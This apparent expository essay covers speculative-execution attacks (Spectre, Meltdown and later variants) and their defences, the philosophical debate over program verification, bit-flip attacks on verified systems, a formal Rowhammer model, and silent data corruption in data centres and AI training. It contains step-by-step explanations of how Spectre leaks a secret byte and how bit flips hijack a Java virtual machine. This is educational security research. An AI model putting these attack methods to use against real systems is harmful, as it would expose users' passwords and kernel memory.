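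A processor often reaches a branch that depends on a value still being fetched from memory, before it can determine which instructions come next. A branch predictor then guesses the path from the outcomes of earlier branches. The processor saves a copy of its registers and runs the guessed path, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess was right, it keeps the results, saving time, and if not, it restores the registers and discards the work. Speculation can run far ahead. On one laptop, the attack by Kocher and colleagues still worked with 188 simple instructions between the branch and the read that leaked the data.

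The rollback restores everything that the instruction set describes, but not the cache, so any data that a discarded instruction fetched from memory stays there. Designers considered this harmless because cache contents affect only speed. Leaving the data there also satisfies the definition of a working abstraction, since the map from the machine's state to the program's state ignores the cache.

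### Reading a secret through a bounds check

The main example in *Spectre Attacks* is an ordinary bounds check. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 bytes and accepts an index from an untrusted source. If the index is below 16, the program reads that entry and uses its value to choose which block of a table to read. The table has 256 blocks, one for each possible byte value. Under the instruction set's rules, an index of 5,000 fails the check and the program reads neither the list nor the table.

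Now suppose that the byte 5,000 places after the start of the list is part of a password and has the value 84. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker supplies valid indexes until the predictor expects the check to pass.
2. The attacker clears the list's length and the second table from the cache.
3. The attacker supplies 5,000. While the processor waits for the length, it guesses that the check will pass, reads the 84 and fetches block 84 of the table.
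4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor restores its registers, so the program never receives the 84.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 blocks. Block 84 is fast because it is in the cache, and the others are slow.

Supplying 5,001 reveals the next byte. The secret has to reach the processor before the length does, which can happen if the victim used the secret recently and it is still in the cache. An attacker who cannot read the second table can call the victim's code again with valid indexes and time its response.

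The timing technique in the last step was much older. Kocher had published timing attacks on cryptography in 1996. Others recovered keys through cache timing in the 2000s, and in 2014 Yarom and Falkner published Flush+Reload, the method that both 2018 papers used. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) points out that the earlier attacks could observe only work that a program was supposed to do. Programmers could protect a cipher against them by rewriting it. Speculation also exposes data that the victim's code is not using.

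### Misdirected predictions and late permission checks

Spectre misdirects the processor's predictions. Besides bounds checks, Kocher and colleagues attacked indirect branches, which jump to an address held in a register or in memory. The processor predicts the destination from a table of recent jumps, using only part of the branch's address to find the entry. An attacker's program can therefore train a prediction that the processor later applies to a different program. That second program briefly jumps to a fragment of its own code that the attacker has chosen because it leaks memory.

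Meltdown exploits a delay in enforcing memory permissions, not a wrong prediction. Operating systems used to include the memory of their privileged core, the kernel, in every program's address space, with a permission bit that barred programs from reading it. When a program on an affected Intel processor read a kernel address, the processor fetched the data before it acted on the permission check. Later instructions had time to use the forbidden value to choose which block of a table to load, as in the Spectre example. The processor then raised an exception and discarded the value, but the block stayed in the cache.

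| | Spectre | Meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A wrong prediction | A permission check that takes effect too late |
| Memory exposed | Whatever the misdirected program may read | Kernel memory, which usually gave access to most or all physical memory |
| Demonstrated in 2018 on | Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors | Intel processors |
| Leak rate in the original paper | About 10 KB/s | 123 KB/s, or 503 KB/s when the attacker suppressed the exceptions |

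Meltdown read memory at 503 KB/s, fast enough to copy 8 gigabytes in four to five hours, with 0.02% of the bytes wrong. Lipp and colleagues used it to recover passwords saved in the Firefox browser. They could not leak kernel memory on AMD or Arm processors, although these also ran instructions after an illegal memory access. They thought a faster version of the attack might work on them.

### How physical is the leak?

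Spectre and Meltdown exploit chips that are working as designed, whereas cosmic rays and Rowhammer make a chip depart from its design. McIlroy and colleagues therefore call the two vulnerabilities design flaws rather than bugs.

One mathematical model of Spectre treats a processor as one machine simulating another, with many internal states that correspond to the same architectural state. If two of those internal states lead to different running times, a program with a clock can tell them apart. The model is deterministic, its clock only counts steps, and it includes nothing about voltages or silicon. A software simulator that reproduced an affected processor cycle by cycle would therefore leak the same secrets to a program that could read the simulated clock. It would reproduce Rowhammer only if it also modelled the charge in the memory cells.

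Physics still explains why the leak exists and how attackers observe it. Main memory is physically slower than a small cache on the processor, so designers added caches and speculation. Attackers observe the leak by measuring elapsed time. But the leak occurs in the microarchitecture, a hidden layer that engineers could have designed differently.

Browser makers first responded by making clocks less precise, but McIlroy and colleagues showed why this cannot stop the attack. On a 3 GHz processor, a read from the fastest cache might take 3 cycles and one from the next cache 12, a difference of 3 nanoseconds. A clock that advances once every 1,000 nanoseconds is too coarse to measure this. But if the attacker repeats the fetch and the read 334 times, the differences add up to more than 1,000 nanoseconds. The same method works for nearly any optimisation, because an optimisation that stopped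 after a fixed number of uses would hardly speed up a long program.

A coarse clock slows the attacker down. McIlroy and colleagues leaked more than 1 KB per second from a C++ program with a precise timer, and more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with an imprecise one. Kocher and colleagues had built a precise clock in JavaScript by running a second thread that only counted.

### What the defences cost

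The main software defence against Meltdown is kernel page-table isolation, which removes nearly all kernel memory from a program's address space, so the processor has no valid address from which to fetch that memory's data. The technique predates Meltdown, as *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains. Its inventors wanted to stop programs from discovering where the kernel was in memory. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it also blocked their attack, except on a few small regions of kernel memory that the processor needs to keep accessible.

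How much kernel page-table isolation, the software fix for Meltdown, slows a program depends on how often the program calls the operating system, because the processor has to switch page tables each time it enters or leaves the kernel. If each call takes an extra 200 nanoseconds, a program that makes 1,000 calls a second loses 0.02% of its time, while one that makes 500,000 loses 10%.

Spectre misdirects programs into reading memory they are allowed to read, so page-table isolation does not stop it. Compilers can insert fences, instructions that delay later reads until the processor has resolved a branch. They can also use masking, which arithmetically changes an out-of-range index to 0 so that even a wrongly predicted path reads nothing secret. Retpolines protect indirect jumps by replacing each one with a return instruction. Processors predict returns with a separate predictor, which the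 retpoline first fills with a harmless destination.

McIlroy and colleagues measured these defences in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, using a benchmark called Octane:

| Defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Fence at every branch | 2.8 times, and up to 5 times on some tests |
| Retpoline at every indirect jump | 1.52 times |
| Masking after many kinds of safety check | 19% |
| Masking of list indexes only | 10% |

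JavaScript is a hard case for retpolines because its compiled code contains many indirect jumps. Using retpolines for indirect calls in WebAssembly, a simpler language that browsers also run, adds at most 2% overhead.

An optimising compiler may also remove masking as redundant, because masking changes nothing on the correct path. One V8 engineer added an optimisation that unintentionally removed some of the masking that another part of the compiler had inserted.

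Chrome eventually relied on site isolation, which runs code from different websites in separate processes. A malicious page may still read all the memory of its own process, but that memory no longer contains other sites' data. McIlroy and colleagues give no figure for the overhead, which includes the memory used by the additional processes.

### Later attacks on the defences

Other researchers found more parts of the processor that leaked in the same way as Meltdown. Some Intel processors delayed replacing the contents of the floating-point registers when they switched programs, so the new program could leak the previous program's values before an exception stopped it. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) recovered the kernel's recent writes from the store buffer, which holds data on its way to memory.

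Most later defences against misdirected indirect branches try to clear the predictor of an attacker's influence, or to separate the kernel's predictions from those of ordinary programs. Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, trace how attackers repeatedly found predictor state that the latest defence had missed:

| Attack | Processors | Defence it defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Retbleed, 2022 | Intel and AMD | Retpolines |
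| Branch History Injection, 2022 | Intel | Hardware separation of user and kernel predictions |
| Inception, 2023 | AMD | The protection for return instructions added after Retbleed |
| Training Solo, 2025 | Intel | Clearing or isolating the record of recent branches on entry to the kernel |
| Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | Intel | The same hardware separation that Branch History Injection had defeated |

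Trujillo and Yan's own attack, disclosed in August 2026, exploits the assumption in many of these defences that the predictor stays clean between the moment a defence cleans it and the moment the kernel uses it. They set a timer so that an interrupt arrives in that gap, and the attacker uses the kernel's handling of the interrupt to corrupt the predictor again. The gap may be only a few instructions long, but an attacker can make it last longer by removing those instructions from the cache, and can try many times.

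On AMD's Zen 2 processors, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy, despite the latest defences. It found the file containing the hashed root password in five of ten attempts, and attempts averaged 18 minutes. AMD said it would release a kernel patch.

On Intel processors, Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions in a kernel module they had installed themselves, but did not build a complete attack. Intel says in its security announcement *TONTOU* (2026) that existing guidance covers the behaviour and that it has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan reply that the guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences do not stop the technique. Both accounts can be true, since the defences can have a gap even if Intel has observed no real-world attack that exploits it.

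Spectre also affects RISC-V processors, which use a much newer instruction set. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found the SiFive P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920 vulnerable to all the major variants. They read kernel memory on the C910 at 338 bytes per second. Software defences written for other processors do not transfer directly to RISC-V, which left these chips less protected.

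In September 2026, the VUSec group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, an attack on just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program is running. Browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel all use such compilers. The attack affects processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, according to Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*, reports that it can leak a Linux root password hash within minutes.

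### Can a programming language still keep secrets?

Many programming languages guarantee that code cannot read outside the data it has been given. Browsers relied on this guarantee to run code from different websites in one process, and some experimental operating systems used it to separate whole programs. Languages enforce the guarantee partly by checking indexes and types, but these checks are branches, and a processor can speculate past them.

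McIlroy and colleagues concluded that this protection had failed on the processors of the time. They argued that in most languages with a timer, an attacker could write a procedure that passes all the language's checks, accepts any address in the process's memory and returns the bit stored there. They called such a procedure a universal read gadget and built examples in several ways.

McIlroy and colleagues also proved, for a simplified processor, that masking stops attacks on conditional branches. But masking does not work against a different kind of speculation, known as variant 4. A processor may guess that a read does not depend on an earlier, unfinished write, and so use the old value. If the old value is a number the attacker chose, and the program now expects a memory address in that place, the processor will read from the attacker's address. This involves no failed check, so there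 is nothing to base a mask on. The team saw no practical way to fix this in software. Redesigning part of V8's compiler might have taken years and would still have left gaps.

This is strong evidence about the processors and compilers of 2019, but it does not prove that languages can never protect secrets. Intel and AMD already offered a setting that blocked variant 4, though it was off by default. Later researchers tried to identify which guarantees software could recover, and under what assumptions. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, treats cryptography separately from the isolation of untrusted code. Isolation is much harder, because a browser has to contain any program an attacker might write, while a cryptographer knows which data is secret and controls the code that handles it.

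The attacks of 2026 support McIlroy and colleagues' pessimism about language-level protection, since just-in-time compilers were still vulnerable. They also weaken the case for site isolation, the alternative that Chrome chose. Site isolation depends on the processor and the kernel to keep processes apart, and an attacker who can read arbitrary kernel memory can often reach other processes' data through it.

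### Stating what a processor may leak

Kocher and colleagues complained in 2018 that nobody could tell whether a given piece of code was safe on all current processors, let alone future ones. They wanted instruction sets to specify what a processor may reveal. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) provided a formal way to do this, and the leakage contracts that Reineke describes build on it.

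Let L(p, s) be the information that the contract allows to leak when program p starts in state s, and let A(p, s) be everything the attacker can measure. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every pair of starting states s and t,

if L(p, s) = L(p, t), then A(p, s) = A(p, t).

The attacker can distinguish two runs only if the contract allows it, so the programmer must ensure that L does not depend on any secret.

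If the earlier bounds check runs once with a secret byte of 84 and once with 85, the program's official execution has the same branches and memory addresses both times, because the check fails and the program reads nothing more. A strict contract might allow only those branches and addresses to leak. But the attacker finds block 84 in the cache in one run and block 85 in the other, so the processor violates the contract and its designer has to fix the problem. A weaker contract might also allow the addresses used on wrongly predicted paths to leak. The processor satisfies that contract, so the programmer has to fix the problem by adding a fence or a mask.

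Cryptographers already follow a rule of this kind, called constant-time programming. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) defines it as not using secrets as the addresses of data or instructions, or as inputs to operations whose duration depends on their inputs. For example, to choose between numbers a and b according to a secret bit s, a program can calculate b + s × (a − b) instead of branching on s. The result is a when s is 1 and b when s is 0, and the processor executes the same instructions either way. This works only if multiplication takes the same time for all inputs. The program's total running time may still vary for other reasons, but it must not depend on the secret.

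The traditional rule covers only the official execution, so a program that follows it can still leak secrets through speculation. *ProSpeCT* (2023) presents a processor design with a proof that speculation is safe for constant-time programs. Guarnieri and colleagues showed that existing verification tools can check the software's side of a contract, for cryptographic code and for sandboxed untrusted code. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* addresses the hardware's side by checking a processor's detailed design.

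All these guarantees depend on A including everything an attacker can measure. Some proposed processors keep speculative reads out of the cache until the processor knows they are needed. Kocher and colleagues had warned that such designs would not be enough, because a discarded instruction can also delay others by occupying a shared part of the processor. Researchers later built attacks in which discarded instructions changed the timing of legitimate memory accesses, leaving a trace in the cache. If A covered only the reads made by discarded instructions, such a processor could be proved secure and still leak.

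## What a proof about a program says about the physical machine

Proofs that programs are correct depend on what their models include, just as leakage contracts do. Program verification starts from a mathematical model of the computer and proves that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do. Let C again stand for what the abstract model predicts, H for what physics does, and R for the map from physical states to abstract ones. The proof shows that C leads from every permitted starting state to a correct result. The real machine's result is then also correct if R(H(p)) = C(R(p)) for the machine's physical state p at every step, but reasoning about C alone cannot establish this premise. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about how much the premise matters.

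### The model between the program and the world

In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The Moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith concluded that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers would have written the specification from the same model of the sky as the program, and that model did not include the Moon.

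Smith distinguished the relationship between a program and a model from the relationship between the model and the world. Logicians have a mathematical theory of the first, but Smith argued that nobody had a theory of the second. A correctness proof shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree, which Smith proposed calling "relative consistency". Suppose a specification asks for two numbers whose product is a given number. A program that always returns 1 and the given number satisfies it, so for 14 it returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. If the specification rules out 1, a program can still return −1 and −14.

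Smith was mainly concerned with models of a computer's surroundings and considered hardware by far the easiest level to get right. But he also mentioned a faulty chip that had caused another false alarm by putting random digits into a count of Soviet missiles. His argument also applies to hardware, because an instruction set is a model of a processor and its memory, and a simulation based on that model cannot show the effects of anything the model leaves out.

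### Fetzer's objection and the replies

*Program Verification* (1988), by the philosopher James Fetzer, argued that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer thought verifiers were using the word "program" in two senses. It can mean an algorithm, which is a logical structure that people can prove things about. It can also mean a program running on a computer, which is part of a physical system, and people can learn how such systems behave only from experience.

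Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart, Nancy Leveson and six others called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that verifiers had never promised an absolute guarantee and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer replied that he was criticizing the position of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field.

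Hoare's statements differ on whether deduction alone can establish what a running program will do. Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) quotes Hoare's claim that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". In another passage, Hoare expected confidence in verified programs to be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which concedes that this confidence still depends on an empirical premise about the hardware.

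The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute. His *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) described verification as applied mathematics, whose conclusions are conditional. If the model fits the machine, the theorem's conclusion holds for the machine. People usually can't prove that the model fits, but they can have good evidence that it does, and models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines. Barwise thought both sides sometimes confused a model with what it represented. Fetzer later wrote in an online post that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about how well the models fit.

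In a letter that Barwise discusses, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that mathematical models fit physical computers very well, because verifiers can extend their proofs down to logic gates, where the difference between the physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is small enough to ignore. Noise margins support this claim for individual gates. But a model can describe each component accurately and still omit an influence between components, as ordinary models of memory omit Rowhammer.

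Later writers have repeated both positions. In *Program and Code* (2022), Hähnle uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what the machine executes, and accuses Fetzer of confusing the two. Hähnle considers the gap between them small in practice, partly because computers correct errors in memory and communication. Leveson moved closer to Smith's position, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

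Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. But Paulson adds that tests of computers generalise less well than a test drive. A computer can resemble a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. With Rowhammer, for example, a memory module can pass ordinary tests and then fail under a particular sequence of reads.

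### Random bit flips against a proved type system

Java virtual machines run untrusted programs in the same memory as trusted code and rely on type checking to keep them apart. Each pointer, a stored memory address, has a type that determines what kind of object it may refer to. The virtual machine rejects any program that could use a pointer of one type to reach an object of another. Researchers had proved this type system sound, in some cases with computer-checked proofs. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) pointed out that every such proof assumes the computer faithfully executes its instruction set.

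The attack program passed the type check. It created one object of class A and filled most of the memory with objects of class B, whose fields all pointed to the A object. It then read these pointers repeatedly until one changed.

A bit flip in a pointer to an A object changes the address by a power of two. If the change is larger than an object, the pointer probably lands on a B object, but the virtual machine still treats it as a pointer to an A. A objects hold an integer at one position where B objects hold a pointer, so the attacker can write any number there as an integer and then use it as an address. This gives access to all the virtual machine's memory. Smaller changes lead to the same result in a slightly different way.

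In a 32-bit pointer, 26 of the bits were useful to the attacker. Since pointers filled most of the virtual machine's memory, about 70% of possible single-bit flips there would let the attack succeed. Govindavajhala and Appel also imitated cosmic rays by flipping random bits anywhere in a computer's physical memory, including the parts that the attack program could not use:

| | IBM virtual machine | Sun virtual machine |
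|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 3,032 | 292 |
| Flips the attack program detected | 1,353 | 154 |
| Successful takeovers | 998 (33%) | 112 (38%) |
| Predicted success rate | 32% | 34% |

They caused real errors by placing a 50-watt spotlight bulb about 2 centimetres from the memory chips. Isolated errors appeared between 80 and 100 °C. They had calculated a 71% chance that the attack on IBM's virtual machine would succeed before an error crashed the computer, and it succeeded at roughly that rate in about 15 trials.

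Govindavajhala and Appel cite an earlier study, which estimated that an error in the stored instructions of ssh, a remote login program, would compromise its security only about 0.1% of the time. The attack on Java succeeded far more often because the attacker wrote the program and could arrange its data to make most errors useful. The importance of a proof's hardware premise therefore depends on more than the rate of hardware errors. Govindavajhala and Appel recommended error-correcting memory, but warned that its designers had planned for natural faults, not coordinated attacks.

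### What the seL4 proofs assume

The operating-system kernel seL4 has a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Its developers state that their proofs assume the hardware works as specified, has not been tampered with, and stays within its rated operating conditions. The proofs also assume that low-level code manages the caches and address translation correctly, and that devices able to write directly to memory are either disabled or trusted. A separate proof about confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, but the developers acknowledge that the model leaves out timing.

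A Rowhammer bit flip in the kernel's memory would violate the first of these assumptions, and a Spectre attack would exploit the gap in the last, but neither would mean there was a mistake in the proofs.

Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, a colleague familiar with the project, what seL4's developers still test. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, and the kernel's performance and timing. They also check that verified functions do what people intended, which is the problem Smith illustrated with 1 and 14.

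### Including Rowhammer in the model

An assumption that memory works as specified gives no guarantee once any bit flips, even if the program never uses that bit. Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, replace it with a weaker assumption that allows for flips. They work with a simple programming language and change only what its memory operations return:

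| Operation | Ordinary result | Result with Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|
| Read a location | A value | A probability distribution over pairs of a value and a memory |
| Write to a location | A new memory | A probability distribution over new memories |

Each memory location has a victim set, the set of locations that an access to it may disturb. After every read or write, a fault function takes the current memory and the victim set and returns a distribution over possible memories. It may change anything in the victim set but nothing outside it. The model does not include charge, voltage or refresh.

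Their first example never writes to x after setting it to 1:

x := 1; while (0 = 0) do y := y + 1.

Suppose that x and y are in adjacent rows and that y starts at 0. To keep the numbers simple, let each access to y have a 1% chance of changing x, far more than on a real chip, and assume that x never changes back. The first pass through the loop reads y. The read returns 0 together with one of two memories, one in which x is still 1 (99%) and one in which it has changed (1%). The program then writes 1 to y, which may disturb x again. After one pass, x is still 1 with probability 0.99², or 98.01%, and after n passes the probability is

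0.99^(2n).

This is about 82% after ten passes and 13% after a hundred. In the ordinary model it remains 100% forever.

Bit flips can also change which instructions run. If a program copies y into x and then compares the two, the branch for unequal values should never run, but it will if a flip changes y between the copy and the comparison.

Faults can even prevent a program from finishing. In another example, a loop subtracts 1 from x on each pass and stops when x reaches 17, but on each pass a fault also adds 2 to x with probability p. The loop has a chance of running forever only if p is greater than one half, since otherwise x is certain to reach 17 eventually. If p is 60% and x starts at 18, the loop runs forever with probability one third. Berger and Naseredini mistakenly write that the loop may run forever for any p between 0 and 1, but this does not affect their main theorem, which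 covers any finite number of steps.

### Why the flip probabilities do not matter

The theorem concerns physical separation, a known defence that leaves unused guard rows between rows of data. It has three conditions:

- an access can change only locations in its victim set, apart from the intended write;
- the victim set of a protected location contains no protected locations;
- the program reads and writes only protected locations.

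Let V(n) be the program's state after n steps without faults, consisting of the protected memory, the instructions still to run, and the list of accesses so far. Let F(n) be the same information with Rowhammer faults. Under the three conditions, for every starting memory and every n,

F(n) = V(n) with probability 1.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. If the two runs match so far, they execute the same next instruction, and any memory access it makes is to the same protected location. A read therefore returns the same value in both runs, and a write stores the same value in both. The fault that follows can change only locations in the victim set, none of which are protected, so the runs still match.

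This holds for every outcome that the fault function allows. The probabilities determine how often each outcome occurs, but the protected state is the same in all of them. The theorem holds even if the fault function corrupts the whole victim set on every access, or if its flips are correlated or chosen by an attacker. By contrast, the protection that PARA and error-correcting codes provide depends on how easily bits flip. Berger and Naseredini checked their proof in Lean, using no axioms beyond Lean's own.

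They also proved that separation preserves secrecy. If a program's observable behaviour does not depend on a secret in the ordinary model, it does not depend on it with Rowhammer either. But the observer in this theorem sees only the protected state. RAMBleed examines flips in the attacker's own memory, so the theorem does not rule it out if the attacker can read rows close to the secret.

Applying the theorem to a whole computer would take more work. The model includes only faults caused by the program's own accesses, so the layout must also keep other programs' accesses at a safe distance. The model does not store the program's instructions in memory, although Seaborn and Dullien's attack on Native Client flipped bits in instructions. Its faults also do not depend on earlier accesses, whereas real flips result from charge lost over many row openings. Berger and Naseredini expect the proof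 to extend to such faults, which is plausible because each step relies only on where flips can occur, not on what causes them.

### A smaller premise to measure

Ordinary verification assumes that accessing one memory location never changes another, which is false for memory vulnerable to Rowhammer. The separation theorem assumes only that an access never changes anything beyond a certain distance from the accessed location. Engineers can test this assumption by repeatedly accessing rows and recording how far away bits flip.

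The safety distance is difficult to measure in practice. Berger and Naseredini say that engineers must measure it on each device because manufacturers do not publish chip layouts. The distance may also depend on the access pattern. Someone who measured only the rows next to an aggressor would have underestimated the reach of Half-Double. A larger safety distance uses more memory. If protected rows must be three rows apart, two out of every three rows hold no protected data.

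No test can show that a flip beyond the chosen distance has a probability of exactly zero, as the theorem requires. A small extension of the argument removes this requirement. If each access has at most probability δ of changing something beyond that distance, the chance that this happens at all during n accesses is at most

n × δ.

For a program that makes a billion accesses, δ must be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to keep this risk below 5%. Tests can support such a figure only for the access patterns they include.

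### Proofs that start from device physics

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has proposed extending formal models to the physics of the chip. He notes that chip companies already use formal methods but concentrate on digital circuits, which leaves many physical ways to attack a system. He considers existing Rowhammer defences makeshift and thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of a memory chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers might use such a model to identify every dangerous access pattern, then translate software into equivalent versions that provably never produce one. In work with the physicist Max Tegmark, Omohundro argues more broadly that the laws of physics place absolute limits on what an AI can do, so proofs based on those laws could constrain even very capable systems. He acknowledges that this would be hard.

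The advantage of Omohundro's approach is that it might cover patterns nobody has thought to test. Researchers discovered Half-Double and RowPress years after Rowhammer, and an accurate physical model might have predicted both.

The main objection is that a proof about a physical machine always depends on some empirical premise. The laws of electromagnetism are extremely well tested, but a model of a chip also needs facts about its materials and defects, such as the positions of charge traps, which vary from cell to cell. Device physicists' earlier models of Rowhammer mispredicted some bit flips, so a valid proof based on them could still have been wrong about real chips.

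This objection rules out certainty, but a proof from physics can still be useful if its premises have better support than those they replace. At present, a measured disturbance distance is probably easier to defend than a complete model of every cell. A physical explanation of why the disturbance weakens with distance would also give engineers more reason to trust their measurements for untested patterns. Neither the measurements nor the model would cover a chip with a manufacturing defect, which engineers can find only by testing that chip.

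## Silent hardware errors in data centres and neural networks, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta separately reported that some processors in their data centres had manufacturing defects that earlier tests had missed. These processors sometimes computed wrong results without raising an error signal, a failure called silent data corruption. Such a defect can keep causing errors for as long as the chip stays in service, whereas a particle strike on a healthy chip produces one wrong result.

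### Cores that computed wrongly

Google's paper, *Cores that don't count*, reported a few faulty cores (the separate processors on a chip) per several thousand machines. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and a matching mistake when decrypting it. It could recover data it had encrypted, but other cores decrypted the same data into gibberish. This core would have passed a common hardware test that encrypts some data, decrypts it on the same core and compares the result with the original.

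Meta traced missing data to a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. A program was using the core to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Meta found such faults in about one device per thousand and attributed them to the silicon, not to cosmic rays.

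Errors can depend on temperature, voltage and clock speed as well as on the data being processed. Google's engineers found that slowing some cores down made errors more frequent. This may be because processors usually lower their voltage along with their clock speed.

Later figures from Google suggest that the problem persists. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that manufacturing tests miss, compared with the 500 or fewer that the industry expects. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations.

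The median defective processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. A fleet of 100,000 processors would contain about 100 that cause silent corruption. If those 100 all failed at the median rate, the fleet would produce about two wrong outputs a day.

### Why ordinary tests miss defective chips

Manufacturers can rarely spend more than several minutes testing a chip, and some chips develop faults only after weeks or months of use. On one Google platform, testing before deployment caught 12% of the defective machines, and later tests caught another 29%. Engineers found 49% by following up warning signs such as crashes, and checks inside critical software found the remaining 10%. Google sent selected suspect chips back to their manufacturers, who could not reproduce the fault in 36% of them.

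An instruction set defines an instruction's result by its inputs, but on a defective chip the result can also depend on what the processor was doing just before. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated processor in which a stuck control signal always indicates that a multiplication's first input is ready. If a program loads 6 and 7 from memory and multiplies them twice, the first multiplication starts before the 6 arrives, uses 0 in its place and produces 0. The second starts after the 6 has arrived and produces 42.

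ITHICA uses such inconsistencies to find defective chips. It modifies ordinary programs to repeat instructions and compare the results. Vavelidou and colleagues ran the modified programs on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective, and detected errors on 100 of them. The comparisons caught 39% more servers than the checks already built into the same programs, but they would miss a core that always makes the same mistake, like Google's encrypting core. Repeating every arithmetic instruction also makes a program take about 2.2 times as long.

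The results also show why short tests miss faults. Most instructions that failed somewhere in a program worked correctly at nearly every other place the program used them. When Vavelidou and colleagues ran single failing instructions in a loop for 100 hours per core, including with inputs that had caused errors before, only one server failed again. Even when one server repeated a program with fixed inputs, the time to the first error ranged from seconds to nearly an hour.

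Companies therefore test servers throughout their working lives. Meta (2022) recommends testing servers both while they are temporarily out of use and while they are doing normal work. Tests designed for one kind of chip may not be enough for another. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study by ByteDance of 23 defective graphics processors from its AI training cluster, found that standard short tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. It attributes many of the faults to ageing, while Mitra and colleagues say Google's chips usually fail much too early for normal wear to be the cause. Both could be right, because the studies cover different hardware.

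### Hardware errors during AI training

Training a large neural network can use thousands of chips for months. The chips repeatedly compute a gradient, which specifies how to change each of the network's weights to reduce its errors, and then combine their results. One chip's mistake can therefore reach every copy of the network.

Most recorded hardware failures are not silent. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. These figures include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

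Ma and colleagues measured how undetected hardware errors affect the training of neural networks. They obtained 15 nodes, each a server with several AI chips, that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. They paired each with a healthy node and trained identical models on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy nodes produced identical results and any difference came from the defective hardware.

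On the worst node, 2.9% of the values in one part of the network were wrong, while some nodes made no errors in that test. The resulting error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. During training from scratch, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) was nearly identical on healthy and defective nodes, but the weights drifted steadily apart. They drifted at similar rates on most nodes, even though some nodes made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that a small error can push training onto a different path, after which the two models diverge even if few more errors occur.

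Ma and colleagues also took an existing language model and trained it further to answer multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, models trained on defective nodes typically gave different answers from the healthy node's model about 5% of the time. Shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7% of the answers, so most of the defective nodes did no more harm than an ordinary random choice in training. But on one node the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong, compared with 91% right on the healthy node.

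Checking for errors also changed how often they occurred. One node rarely produced errors when the researchers compared results after each part of the network, but produced them at every step when results were compared only once per step. The frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy, which probably reduced the stress that triggered the defect.

Checking matrix multiplications with row and column sums did not reliably detect these errors. Ma and colleagues suggest recalculating some of the work on a spare set of chips and comparing the gradients. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It checks for abnormal changes to the weights and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. The method worked in tests with deliberately introduced errors on models of up to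 1.3 billion weights.

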